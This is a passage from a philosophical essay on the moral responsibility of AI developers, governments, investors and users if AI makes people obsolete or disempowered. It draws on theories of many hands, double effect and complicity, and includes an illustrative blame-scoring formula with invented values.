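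He also told Patel that succession is inevitable, whether to AI or to people augmented by it. He argues that no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he gave the same four reasons in a speech and blamed public fear of AI partly on politics. Even if all four are true, they don't establish whether succession would be good. Sutton accepts this, since he told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad.

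Patel accepted the four points but objected that kinship is not much comfort. The Nazis were human too, he said, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. He also compared AI to the Russian Revolution, arguing that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it.

Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over nuclear weapons or nation states, and that humanity's record is far from perfect. Most individuals do have little influence, though a government that ignores millions of them may fall. But an AI that no longer needed people might be able to ignore them all.

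Sutton also thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future should go a particular way. The objection is awkward for someone who welcomes designed successors, because designing them is itself a very large-scale attempt to shape the future. Patel suggested bringing up AI as parents bring up children, trying to make it honest and unwilling to do harm but not planning its whole life. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on universal values but accepted that change should be voluntary.

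### Consent, consciousness and human continuation

Sutton's condition that change should be voluntary is very hard to meet. People who buy a chatbot are not agreeing that AI should replace humanity, and even a majority vote would impose replacement on the minority. Consent would be much more plausible if anyone who declined could go on living securely among other people. But they could rely on that only if they, or someone on their side, had enough power to protect it.

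People alive now also have interests that a better future does not cancel. Killing a man to replace him with someone happier is murder. Supporters of a worthy successor could answer that nobody needs to die early, because people might simply have fewer children until none were left. That would avoid the killing, but it would not explain why people had to disappear when superior minds could exist alongside them. To justify replacement, a supporter has to show that there is not room for both, or argue, like the utilitarians criticised in AI Frontiers' commentary, that humans use resources that could produce more wellbeing in AIs.

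The successors might also not be conscious. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals, and it is an open question whether a machine could be highly intelligent without feeling anything. If it could, the successors might fill the galaxy with science and music that nobody enjoyed. Asking them would not settle the matter, because a system that had learned from human writing might describe feelings whether or not it had any.

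This doubt does not defeat the case for successors by itself. Suppose that an unconscious civilisation is worth nothing, that a conscious one would be worth k times as much as humanity's future, and that the chance of the successors being conscious is p. Someone who cared only about expected value would favour replacement whenever

p × k > 1

If conscious successors would be 10 times as valuable as humans, replacing humans has the higher expected value whenever the chance that the successors are conscious is above 10%. But replacement would be permanent, and people might learn more about consciousness by waiting. In a future lasting a million years, a century's delay would use up only 0.01% of the time available. If the chance that the successors are conscious is 50%, replacing humans immediately would carry a 50% risk of losing everything of value. The uncertainty is therefore a strong reason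 for delay, even for someone who would welcome conscious successors.

The last objection is that humanity's continuation matters to people in its own right. Parents do not want to exchange their child for a more gifted one, and speakers of a dying language are not consoled by hearing that a better one will replace it. People also do much of what they do expecting others to carry it on, such as the next members of their family or religion. Sutton might answer that AIs could carry these things on too, as humanity's heirs. People who came to see AIs as heirs would lose less by being replaced, but those who did not would get little comfort from being told that they could choose to see them that way.

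A critic could call this attachment to humanity a prejudice, like the loyalty to race or nation that people have used to excuse terrible wrongs. But those wrongs had victims, and a decision not to build successors harms no AI, because there is nobody yet to harm. That would change once conscious AIs existed. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's warning against keeping AIs in an inferior position, and if AIs could suffer, people would owe them decent treatment. That might limit how people could use or control them, but it would not oblige people to give up their own future.

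## When builders are responsible for an outcome that many hands produce

Suppose AI does take away people's income or influence, and that this is as bad as it sounds. Thousands of engineers will have helped cause it, along with executives, investors, ministers and many customers. Hardly any of them could have prevented it alone. The argument's fifth premise nevertheless singles out the builders as people who contribute knowingly and voluntarily.

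Blame usually requires wrongdoing as well as contribution, foresight and control, because people often harm one another knowingly and freely without doing wrong. A baker who makes better bread may ruin the baker across the street. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observed that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's disappointment. He thought the losers had no right to be protected from that disappointment unless the winner had used force, fraud or treachery.

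A builder can make the same defence, and it works well for narrow obsolescence. The engineers who put the human computers out of work did not wrong them by designing a better way to do sums. But people accept losing a competition partly because they can enter another, and because they benefit as customers when other people compete. If AI left them with nothing to sell, they would have nowhere else to compete and little money to spend. And Mill was writing about disappointed competitors, not about people who lose their lives or their say in how a government treats them.

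### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People tend to respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or everybody. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to judge each official individually by what they caused and what they chose.

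Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, also applies this to companies, and uses the Gulf of Mexico oil spill as one example. On the usual test, a person causes an outcome if it would not have happened without them. Many employees of a large organisation fail that test, because a colleague would have done the same job. But if this excused one employee, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore also counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had nobody else done enough to produce the outcome. If two managers each approve a faulty product, and either approval would have been enough to release it, both caused the release.

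He also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. It may be impossible to say who caused the environmental harm from the spill, but much easier to say who failed to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. The same method would work for some of what AI companies do. Nobody could say who caused human obsolescence, but if a company released a model after its own tests had shown that users could not spot the model's mistakes, an investigator could find out who saw the results and who signed off on the release.

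Even so, Thompson concedes that the combined faults of individuals can fall far short of the damage. In the case of obsolescence, they might add up to very little. Thompson describes people who neglected their duties before the oil spill, whereas the hospital managers who gradually came to depend on an AI system made a sensible decision every year. If people become obsolete in that way, an investigator will find many causes but few faults, even with a more precise description of the outcome. This makes the problem harder than in Thompson's own cases.

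Computers had already made it harder to hold anyone to account. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply a 1996 warning by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum to machine learning. Besides the problem of many hands, she described developers who treat bugs as unavoidable, people who blame the computer as though it were a moral actor, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its manufacturer had replaced the mechanical safety locks of earlier models with software. The software contained errors, and operators saw so many trivial fault messages that they routinely pressed a key and carried on. The programmer, the managers and the operators could each blame someone else.

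### What AI developers say in their own defence

Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) find similar excuses among AI developers in *Excuses, excuses*. They argue that the industry hardly treats developers as moral agents, even though developers are central to the business. The paper brings together earlier studies that asked developers about their responsibilities. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025) puts the number of studies at twelve and lists four common excuses.

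Some developers say they are responsible only for the uses they intended. Others say that they could not have known how people would use the system, or that their employer left them no choice. Still others excuse harms such as bias and unemployment as an inevitable part of progress. Griffin and her co-authors reply that anyone who can foresee misuse should at least design against it, that developers usually have some discretion over how a model works, and that they can prepare for harms they expect.

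They answer the plea of ignorance by saying that developers choose and refine the data, so they are best placed to anticipate misuse. This is convincing for a program that screens job applicants, since the people who chose its data can check whether it rejects women more often than men. It is less convincing for obsolescence, because an engineer may know a training set thoroughly without knowing how a government would behave if it no longer needed tax from wages. The studies also cover developers in general, so they are poor evidence of how often people at frontier laboratories use these excuses.

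Griffin has since interviewed more than 40 senior developers for her doctorate. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says that legal responsibility should rest with the companies that deploy AI, or with their chief executives, but that developers should still have to account for their choices. She mentions the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which an algorithm flagged single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. The public debate never included the people who set those parameters. Griffin does not expect machines to rule people soon, so her case for holding developers to account does not depend on the forecast that people will become obsolete.

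Builders who say their employer left them no choice are claiming that they lacked control. Thompson compares this plea to Aristotle's example of a sea captain in a storm, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain did not choose the storm, but he chose how to respond, and a fair judge would ask what alternatives he had. An engineer can object to a release or refuse a task, but cannot stop the company. A chief executive may be unable to stop the industry, but can decide which products the company sells, how long it tests them and what laws it lobbies for. The need to compete may therefore excuse a company for building AI at all without excusing how it did so. More senior people also have more choices, so they should bear more of the blame.

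### Machines that nobody can predict

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines undermine the traditional practice of holding a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Nobody can fully predict what a machine will do once it learns from experience, so he thought it would be unfair to blame its makers or hold them liable. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

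This gap excuses builders less than they might claim, because people can often predict the kind of harm when they cannot predict the particular one. A man who lets a tiger loose in a town does not know whom it will attack, but he is still to blame for releasing an animal he could not control. Thompson says much the same about executives, who can be responsible without foreseeing which subordinate will cut corners if they know that the incentives make it likely. A builder who says that nobody can predict what the model will do is admitting that they knew it was unpredictable when they released it.

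*Mele's Digital Zygote* sets out the related argument that developers control the design and training of a neural network and are negligent if they fail to prevent a foreseeable bad decision. The article points out that features of neural networks seem to rule out this foreseeability. It also mentions that if there were accepted professional standards for training and testing, a developer who ignored them would deserve blame even if no one could have predicted the result. Similarly, a surgeon who does not wash her hands is at fault even if she could not have known which patient would fall ill.

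Others doubt that machines have created a new kind of responsibility gap. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the problem reduces either to the problem of many hands or to whether a group can be responsible as a group. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* places responsibility with the people who design a system and delegate tasks to it, because the system lacks the understanding that moral agency requires. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) accepts that gaps exist but thinks AI itself does not cause them. She is sceptical of blame in general and considers the people and agendas behind AI a greater moral concern than the machines' opacity.

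Matthias's problem concerns machines that do something their makers did not expect, but people could become obsolete because machines did exactly what their makers promised. A developer can expect an accounting program to do the accounts well without being able to predict how the rest of society will respond. For example, Korinek and Suh disagree with Restrepo about wages, and a builder who has read both still does not know which to believe. The builder is therefore uncertain about how large the risk is, but people can still be to blame for taking risks.

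### Intention, recklessness and negligence

A person intends a harm if they aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. They are reckless if they know there is a serious risk of it and go ahead without sufficient justification. They are negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person in their position would have noticed. Most people blame intention more than recklessness, and recklessness more than negligence.

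*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) argues that developers are at least partly responsible for whatever they could reasonably have foreseen, including outcomes they did not want. Trusilo and Danks imagine a machine that kills a stranger whenever a certain person takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If that person has never heard of the machine, they cause a death but are not to blame for it. But someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land.

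Trusilo and Danks, writing about civilian AI that ends up in wars, allow that developers may reduce or even cancel their responsibility by taking steps against the harm, such as testing what a system can do from several perspectives, marking its internal weights so that others can trace it, and monitoring how people use it. Equivalent steps against obsolescence are harder to identify, since a company can hardly refuse to sell to employers as it could to an army. It could, however, design products that keep their users in practice, publish figures on the work its models are replacing, and support taxes on its own profits. Doing all this would give a builder a better defence, though a weak one if the measures had no prospect of working.

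What a builder could foresee depends on the loss. Lost jobs are the easiest to foresee, because people have associated them with new machines for centuries. Dependence is nearly as easy, at least for anyone who has read Bainbridge. Gradual disempowerment is a more elaborate idea, and an engineer who had never come across it in 2015 was hardly negligent. By 2026 researchers had set it out at length, in papers that people at the laboratories had helped to write, so a senior builder who had still never considered it would have less excuse. Hubinger has said that he puts the chance of extinction above 10%, which rules out negligence in his case because he has noticed the risk. A critic would have to show that he lacks sufficient reason to run it.

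Whether a reason is sufficient also depends on who bears the risk. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten if the disease would otherwise kill them all and the patient agrees, but she may not perform it on a stranger in the street, however good the odds. Builders impose their risk on people most of whom never agreed to it, so even if the benefits outweighed the risk, that would not completely answer the charge of recklessness.

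### What builders say they are trying to do

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it says it will try to build AGI itself. It also commits to not helping anyone use AI in ways that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

A machine that outperforms people at most valuable work makes them obsolete at that work by Danaher's definition, as long as employers adopt it. So OpenAI is aiming at something very close to this kind of obsolescence. But this does not imply that OpenAI wants people to lose their income, since an outperformed worker may still be worth hiring or may live well without a job. OpenAI's commitment about concentrated power is evidence that it does not want people to lose their influence, although keeping such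 a commitment is harder than making it.

Mechanize, a start-up that three AI researchers founded in 2025, is more direct. It announced that it would produce simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable full automation of the economy. It measured its market by the total wages of the world's workers, about $60 trillion a year. Its founders argue that full automation would make people much richer. But if they succeed, nobody will need human labour, and they cannot call that an accident because full automation is their stated goal.

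Heads of AI laboratories have also predicted job displacement without making it their aim. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. In his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that whole classes of jobs would go away, but that the world would get rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they never could before.

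The employment figures so far are much milder than Amodei's forecast, though his five years are not up. Whether he believed his forecast matters most in judging him. If he did, he kept building something he expected to put a great many people out of work, and he needs a justification. Griffin suspects that company heads have a financial incentive to talk as if AGI were close. If an executive exaggerated a forecast to attract investors, it would be weaker evidence that they foresaw the harm, but they would have misled people about their livelihoods. Public warnings count somewhat in a builder's favour because they give people time to prepare, but warning people does not mean they have consented.

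### Obsolescence as a goal and as a side effect

Catholic moral theologians developed the doctrine of double effect for actions with both good and bad results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* distinguishes causing grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end from causing it as a means to that end. The journal Health Care Ethics USA lists the four traditional conditions. The act must not be immoral in itself, the person must intend the good effect, the bad effect must not produce the good one, and the good must be in proportion to the bad. A doctor may therefore give a dying patient enough morphine to stop the pain, knowing that it might shorten the patient's life, but may not kill the patient to stop the pain.

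One way to tell a means from a side effect is to ask whether the plan would still work if the harm didn't occur. If the doctor's patient lived on without pain, the doctor would be delighted. Suppose a company sells AI to a law firm that then dismisses forty clerks. If all forty inherited fortunes the next morning, the firm's plan would work just as well. Replacing the clerks is a means because the plan depends on it, while their poverty is a side effect because the plan would work without it.

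Suppose an investor pays for the same AI to break a strike. This plan works only if the workers lose their bargaining power, so the harm is the means, and the doctrine of double effect would forbid it whatever the benefits. The same would be true of a ruler who automated his army so that he could ignore public opinion. For most builders, though, the public's loss of influence is not part of the plan, and they would succeed just as well if people kept their influence.

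| Loss | Builder who wants to cure diseases | Company that sells AI to replace staff | Ruler who automates his army to ignore the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usefulness at a job** | Side effect | Means | Means |
| **Income** | Side effect | Side effect | Side effect |
| **Influence** | Side effect | Side effect | Means |

Even when a loss is a side effect, the good has to be in proportion to it. Builders who expect AI to end disease and poverty can point to a very large good, but they have to weigh it against the chance that people permanently lose their influence, or die. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer added the condition that soldiers must try to reduce the harm to civilians, even at some risk to themselves. For builders, a similar condition would mean giving up some revenue or some of their lead to protect the people they displace, rather than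 merely regretting the damage.

Many philosophers reject the doctrine because they think results matter more than plans. The forty clerks may well agree, since they are equally poor whether their poverty was part of the plan or a side effect. But even the doctrine's critics could accept that, in practice, someone who needs a harm for their plan to succeed will resist attempts to prevent it, whereas someone who only foresees it has less reason to.

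### Anders on making more than people can imagine

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote much of his work in response to the atomic bomb, argued in *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956) that decent people can build terrible things because people can now produce far more than they can imagine. He called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people, but nobody can picture a hundred thousand deaths, let alone mourn them. People's feelings lag so far behind their abilities that the largest acts may trouble them less than small ones.

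The division of labour widens the gap, since an engineer who spends a year reducing a model's memory use never sees anything that looks like harm. Devdiscourse reports something similar in its account of the 2025 study, where developers showed exceptional technical foresight but were much less able to imagine how others might misuse what they built. The gap might also explain how someone can estimate a 10% chance of human extinction and then go back to work, since they can easily write down the number but can't feel anything in proportion to it.

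Anders concluded that people have a duty to stretch their imagination until it catches up with what they make. The limits he described might seem to excuse builders, since nobody can fairly blame people for lacking a power that humans do not have. Still, the duty he proposed seems partly right. A builder can't picture a billion people without influence, but could spend a week with one town that has lost its main employer. If imagination can never fully catch up, builders also have a reason not to rely on how alarmed they feel.

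### Jonas's duty to future people

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas asked what people should do when they cannot know the consequences of a new technology. He proposed that they act only in ways compatible with genuine human life continuing on earth. He modelled this duty on parents' duty to a newborn, who can offer nothing in return. He thought modern technology had made people responsible for preserving human life because it had given them the power to end or disfigure it.

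Jonas dealt with uncertainty by giving the bad forecast priority over the good one. He held that people may gamble with their own property, and sometimes with a little of what belongs to others, but never with the existence or essential character of humanity as a whole. He allowed a leader to risk everything to escape a supreme evil, but not to improve a tolerable life. This distinction counts against builders who justify a risk to humanity by the prospect of great abundance, since people can live without abundance. It counts less against those who believe AI is the only way to prevent some other catastrophe, if they can give grounds for that belief.

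The standard objection is that such a rule would forbid far too much, because someone can imagine a way for almost any technology to lead to disaster. Electricity, for example, made possible both modern medicine and the machines that people now fear. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, adds in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that extreme caution would also forbid the bans it recommends, because banning a technology carries risks too. If AI would have found a treatment for the next pandemic, a ban on AI might lead to millions of deaths.

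A defender of Jonas can narrow the rule to harms that would affect all of humanity and could not be undone, and ask for a credible account of how each would happen. The rule would then permit an AI that reads scans but forbid a system that nobody could withdraw and that had a credible chance of taking control from everyone. This removes most of the absurd prohibitions, but it creates a difficulty peculiar to gradual disempowerment. If people lose their influence in ten thousand small steps, no single step puts humanity at stake, so a builder could take every step without breaking the rule. The rule would have to apply to whole programmes of development, which only a government or an entire industry could stop.

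### The shares of governments, investors and users

In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, Leo XIV (2026) argues that technology is not neutral, because the people who "devise, finance, regulate, and use it" all leave their mark on it. He does not consider it inherently evil or an enemy of humanity. In discussing who shares responsibility for AI, he assigns a particular responsibility to developers.

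The experiment on Turkish school pupils illustrates both claims, because whether a chatbot harmed their learning depended largely on its design. Developers make such choices before anyone else can, and they usually know more about the alternatives than their customers do. That is a good reason to give them particular responsibility, though it applies more strongly to a product's design than to what a whole economy does with it.

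Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical on 25 May 2026. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers, and asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". His candour is helpful, but it also means that builders like him cannot plead ignorance of these pressures. A builder who knows that money is distorting his judgement has a reason to accept outside controls that he cannot overrule, just as a judge who knows that she is biased should hand the case to someone else.

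The other groups in the encyclical's list meet the conditions for blame to different degrees.

| Group | Contribution | What it can foresee | What it can do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governments** | Fund research, buy AI, write the rules or fail to | How much of their revenue still comes from people's work | Bind every company in the country at once |
| **Investors** | Pay for computing power and staff | Which work a company tells them it will automate | Set conditions, or put their money elsewhere |
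| **Users** | Pay for products and stop doing tasks themselves | Some loss of their own skills | Stop using a product, while they still can |

Governments bear the most responsibility after the builders, and perhaps more than the builders for the loss of influence. An engineer who refuses to automate a job may only delay its automation, but a parliament can tax the profits and require hospitals to train staff, and its laws apply to every company in its jurisdiction. Governments also have a duty to look after their citizens that private companies do not have. Ministers can argue that other countries would overtake theirs, and that risk seriously limits some policies, but not all. If governments fail to act, the companies are still responsible for their own part.

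Builders need investors' money, and a venture capitalist who backs a company because it promises to automate all work knows what that money is for. A nurse whose pension fund owns a small stake in the same company probably does not know, and she did not choose the investment. It would be unreasonable to expect her to study it.

Most users have the weakest connection to the outcome. One subscription makes almost no difference, the harm to society is hard for one user to see, and someone whose employer requires AI may have to use it to keep their job. Large customers are more closely connected. A company that replaces its junior staff with AI decides how the technology will affect their lives, and it may understand that effect better than the laboratory does.

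Saying that everybody shares responsibility can also excuse everybody, and Thompson warns that nobody is then likely to act. He proposes worrying less about dividing the blame for past failures and instead appointing particular people, in advance, to oversee an organisation and correct its faults. If harm then occurs, it will be clear who should have acted. This approach suits obsolescence because most of the harm, if it comes, still lies ahead. A government might, for example, require one office to report each year on which public services could no longer run without AI, and to propose ways to restore their ability to do so.

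Thompson says that such overseers need to be independent and to know a lot about what they oversee, and that these requirements conflict. Inspectors of oil companies who hope for a job in the industry are not independent, but people who have never worked in it may not know what to look for. The conflict is likely to be worse with AI, since many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them.

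## What makes a contributor complicit

Employers decide whom to dismiss and ministers decide which offices to automate. If an engineer at a frontier AI laboratory shares responsibility when people lose jobs or a say in government because of AI, it is because of her connection to what others do. Complicity is responsibility that comes from contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong or harm that others do. Two leading accounts of complicity differ on whether contributing or taking part is what matters.

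### Kutz on taking part

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000) argues in *Complicity* that people can be responsible for a harm their group causes even if they made no difference to it or could not have controlled whether it happened. Most people assume that responsibility requires both, but then nobody would be responsible for what a large group did, as Thompson also warned.

Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. About 8,000 men flew in 1,000 aircraft. Discussions of the case usually put the dead at 35,000, though a commission of historians later concluded that no more than 25,000 died. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk he gave, points out that just as many people would have died if 999 aircraft had flown. Every crewman could therefore say that he had made no difference and had no control over the outcome.

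Kutz holds the crewmen accountable anyway. Under his complicity principle, a person answers for what others do if he intentionally takes part in the wrong they do or the harm they cause, however little difference he makes. His "participatory intention", the intention to do his part in what the group is doing, links him to the others' actions. A navigator who plots the course to Dresden intends to do his part in the raid, so the raid is something he did with the others.

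In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz treats this intention as a threshold. Once someone crosses it, what he must answer for depends on his position and his relation to the victims. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the crewmen should not be accused of homicide, but they should feel regret, remember what happened, and perhaps work for peace with post-war Germany. Someone who was at home in Iowa that night has none of these obligations.

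A researcher who joins a laboratory to help it develop AGI has a participatory intention in much the same sense. She is therefore accountable for what the laboratory does, even if its models would have been almost the same without her. Kutz also considers participants who fail or refuse to see how their work adds to a collective harm, and an engineer who thinks only about a model's memory use might be one of them. It is less clear that the researcher is accountable for what an employer does when he buys the model and dismisses his clerks, because he does not join her project by becoming a customer.

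### Lepora and Goodin on contributing

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin look for a causal link instead. They hold that people can be complicit without joining anything. A man who gives money to a Boy Scout at his door contributes to the troop's project, but he does not become a member or act together with the boys. Lepora and Goodin think Kutz blurs this distinction.

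On their account, someone is complicit if she meets three conditions. Her act contributes, or could contribute, to another person's wrong, and she does not do it by accident or against her will. She knows, or could and should have known, that it contributes. She also knows, or could and should have known, that what the other person is doing is wrong.

A contributor can be complicit without wanting the wrong to happen. Lepora and Goodin imagine a doctor who takes a large fee to prescribe sedatives for a woman, knowing that she will secretly drug her husband with them. The doctor wants only the money, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another, but he is still complicit in what she does to her husband. A company that sells AI to a customer, knowing that the customer will misuse it, is in a similar position, even if the company cares only about being paid.

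The two accounts agree about Dresden, for different reasons. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution "potentially essential" if, looking ahead, there is some realistic course of events in which the wrong would not happen without it. If four marksmen shoot a prisoner at once, no single shot makes a difference, but each would have if the other three guns had jammed. Lepora and Goodin say the same of the pilots. They also suggest that the pilots' actions together made up the firebombing, which would make the pilots more than contributors.

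The accounts differ on whether people who help from outside are complicit. A power company that knowingly supplies a reckless laboratory contributes to what the laboratory does, but hardly takes part in it. Lepora and Goodin would call the company complicit, but under Kutz's principle it probably would not be.

For Lepora and Goodin, being complicit means only that a person has "a case to answer", and the answer may be a good one. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the forces that had carried it out controlled many of the refugee camps and diverted aid to strengthen themselves. Lepora and Goodin argue that aid organisations were complicit in the militias' abuse of the refugees, but that medical help was justified at the height of a cholera epidemic that killed more than 80,000 people in ten days. They prefer to say that the organisations contributed to a wrong for a sufficient reason, rather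 than that good intentions kept them from being complicit. A builder who believes her presence makes AI safer could make a similar case, but she would need evidence about what it achieves.

### The formula for blame

Lepora and Goodin measure how much blame an act of complicity deserves "pro tanto", meaning before anyone weighs it against the good the act did. As *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets it out, their formula is

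CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

| Symbol | Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| **CB** | Complicit blameworthiness | How much blame the contributor deserves |
| **BF** | Badness | How bad the principal wrong is |
| **RF** | Responsibility | Whether the contributor is responsible for the act at all, which depends on V, Kc and Kw |
| **V** | Voluntariness | How freely the contributor acted |
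| **Kc** | Knowledge of contributing | Whether they knew, or should have known, that they were contributing |
| **Kw** | Knowledge of the wrong | Whether they knew, or should have known, that the other person's act was wrong |
| **CF** | Contribution | How much the act contributed, or could have |
| **SP** | Shared purpose | How far the contributor wanted what the wrongdoer wanted |

The badness factor concerns how bad the wrong is, which is separate from how much the wrongdoer is to blame. Lepora and Goodin give the example of Sam, who threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. Likewise, a minister who automated his ministry under extreme pressure might have an excuse that the company selling him the system would not have.

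An act contributes more to a wrong if few further decisions are needed before the wrong occurs, or if nobody can reverse the act's effects. A contribution is also larger if the contributor helped make the plan. Of two scientists who work on a nuclear bomb, one may have helped decide to build it while the other did a technical job for pay. Both are complicit, but their roles differ greatly.

Lepora and Goodin also define the "centrality" of a contribution as the share of possible routes to the wrong that require it, weighted by how likely each route is. Suppose a government wants an AI system that will let it ignore its citizens. There is a 60% chance that it would get the system from a particular laboratory, a 30% chance that it would get it from a rival, and a 10% chance that it would build its own. If the laboratory's chief executive has to approve the sale, his approval is necessary only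 on the first route, so its centrality is 0.6.

### Five people graded

In this example, the government buys the laboratory's system and uses it to replace officials and police who could have refused orders. The principal wrong is the government's use of the system to escape its citizens' control. The table scores five people who contributed to that wrong. Every factor runs from 0 to 1, and the badness factor is 1 for all five people. Lepora and Goodin make responsibility zero if voluntariness or either kind of knowledge is zero, and multiplying the three is the simplest way to do this. All the values are invented to show how the formula works.

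| Person | V | Kc | Kw | RF | CF | SP | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chief executive** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.504 |
| **Pretraining researcher** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| **Safety researcher** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.036 |
| **Chip-tool engineer** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |
| **Paying user** | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0001 |

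The chief executive approved the sale, knew roughly what the government wanted, and had some sympathy with its wish for officials who never object. The pretraining researcher works on the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. He knew the laboratory sold to governments but gave little thought to what those governments might do, while the safety researcher thought about it a great deal. The chip-tool engineer works on chipmaking machines at another firm, and the user pays for a subscription to get help with her letters.

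The ranking of the two researchers is the least certain result. If the government would never have trusted the system without the safety researcher's work on its reliability, her contribution might be 0.2 instead of 0.05. Her score would then be 0.144, above the pretraining researcher's 0.08, because she understood the danger better than he did. She ranks above him if her contribution exceeds about 0.11. Her job might also make her more blameworthy. Lepora and Goodin say that a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer is more to blame than other people on the beach, because she has a special duty to help. A safety researcher who saw the danger and kept quiet would be in a similar position, but the formula doesn't account for such duties.

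Greater knowledge could also move the chip-tool engineer up the order. If she read a newspaper article that published the government's plan, her Kc and Kw might both rise to 1. That would raise her score from 0.01 to 0.05, above the safety researcher's in the table. The user would still come last after reading the same article, since full knowledge would raise her score only to 0.001.

The chief executive ranks first under most changes, but not if he had little choice. If the government threatened to imprison him, V might fall to 0.1 and his score to 0.056, below the pretraining researcher's. If the wrong were half as bad, everyone's score would fall but the order would stay the same.

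The second part of the formula is harder to accept. Suppose the user knows everything and half shares the government's purpose, because she dislikes her fellow citizens and wants the government to ignore them. Her score is 0.501, almost the same as the chief executive's, although all she did was pay for a subscription. This happens because the formula does not multiply shared purpose by the size of the contribution. She may be a worse person than the user who only wanted help with letters, but she hardly seems as much to blame for what the government did as the man who sold it the system. Anyone using the formula would have to keep SP small for people who contribute very little.

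The results also depend on who committed the wrong. If the charge is that the laboratory recklessly released a system that nobody could safely withdraw, the chief executive's decision is part of the wrong. Lepora and Goodin would call him a co-principal, which they consider worse than being complicit, and would not apply the formula to him. His researchers would still be contributors, now to the laboratory's wrong.

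*Digital complicity* (2018), which applies the framework to technology companies, makes a similar distinction about Facebook. It treats the company as a co-principal in designing a product to hold users' attention, but as a contributor to the spread of propaganda that other people wrote. It does not accept ignorance as a full excuse. Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook vice-president, said that he and his colleagues "kind of knew something bad could happen", though they had not imagined what actually happened. In the formula, a builder who avoids thinking about the consequences gets a high score for knowledge, because she could and should have known.

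### Ways of helping

In *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016), Gregory Mellema distinguishes between enabling, facilitating and condoning a harm. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* illustrates the first two with an assassination. A dealer who sells the assassin a rifle enables the killing, because he supplies something the assassin needs. Someone who advises the assassin on the best place to shoot from only facilitates it, because the assassin could probably have found an adequate spot alone. Condoning a wrong means letting it pass as though it were acceptable.

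The pretraining researcher enables the government's wrong, because without a trained model there would be no system to sell. An engineer who makes the system cheaper to run may only facilitate it. Colleagues who are unconcerned when they hear that the laboratory skipped its safety tests are condoning what it did.

Mellema holds that complicity requires a contributing act, and colleagues who shrug at a release that has already happened cannot contribute to it. But they can make the next release more likely if managers learn that nobody will object. Lepora and Goodin likewise treat condoning as a possible contribution to a practice that continues.

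Mellema also thinks that complicity is always blameworthy, so on this view a safety researcher who had done far more good than harm would not be complicit. Lepora and Goodin would call her complicit but justified. The disagreement is partly about words, but calling her complicit has the advantage of reminding her that she is contributing to something wrong, and that she could lose that justification if the laboratory stopped listening to her.

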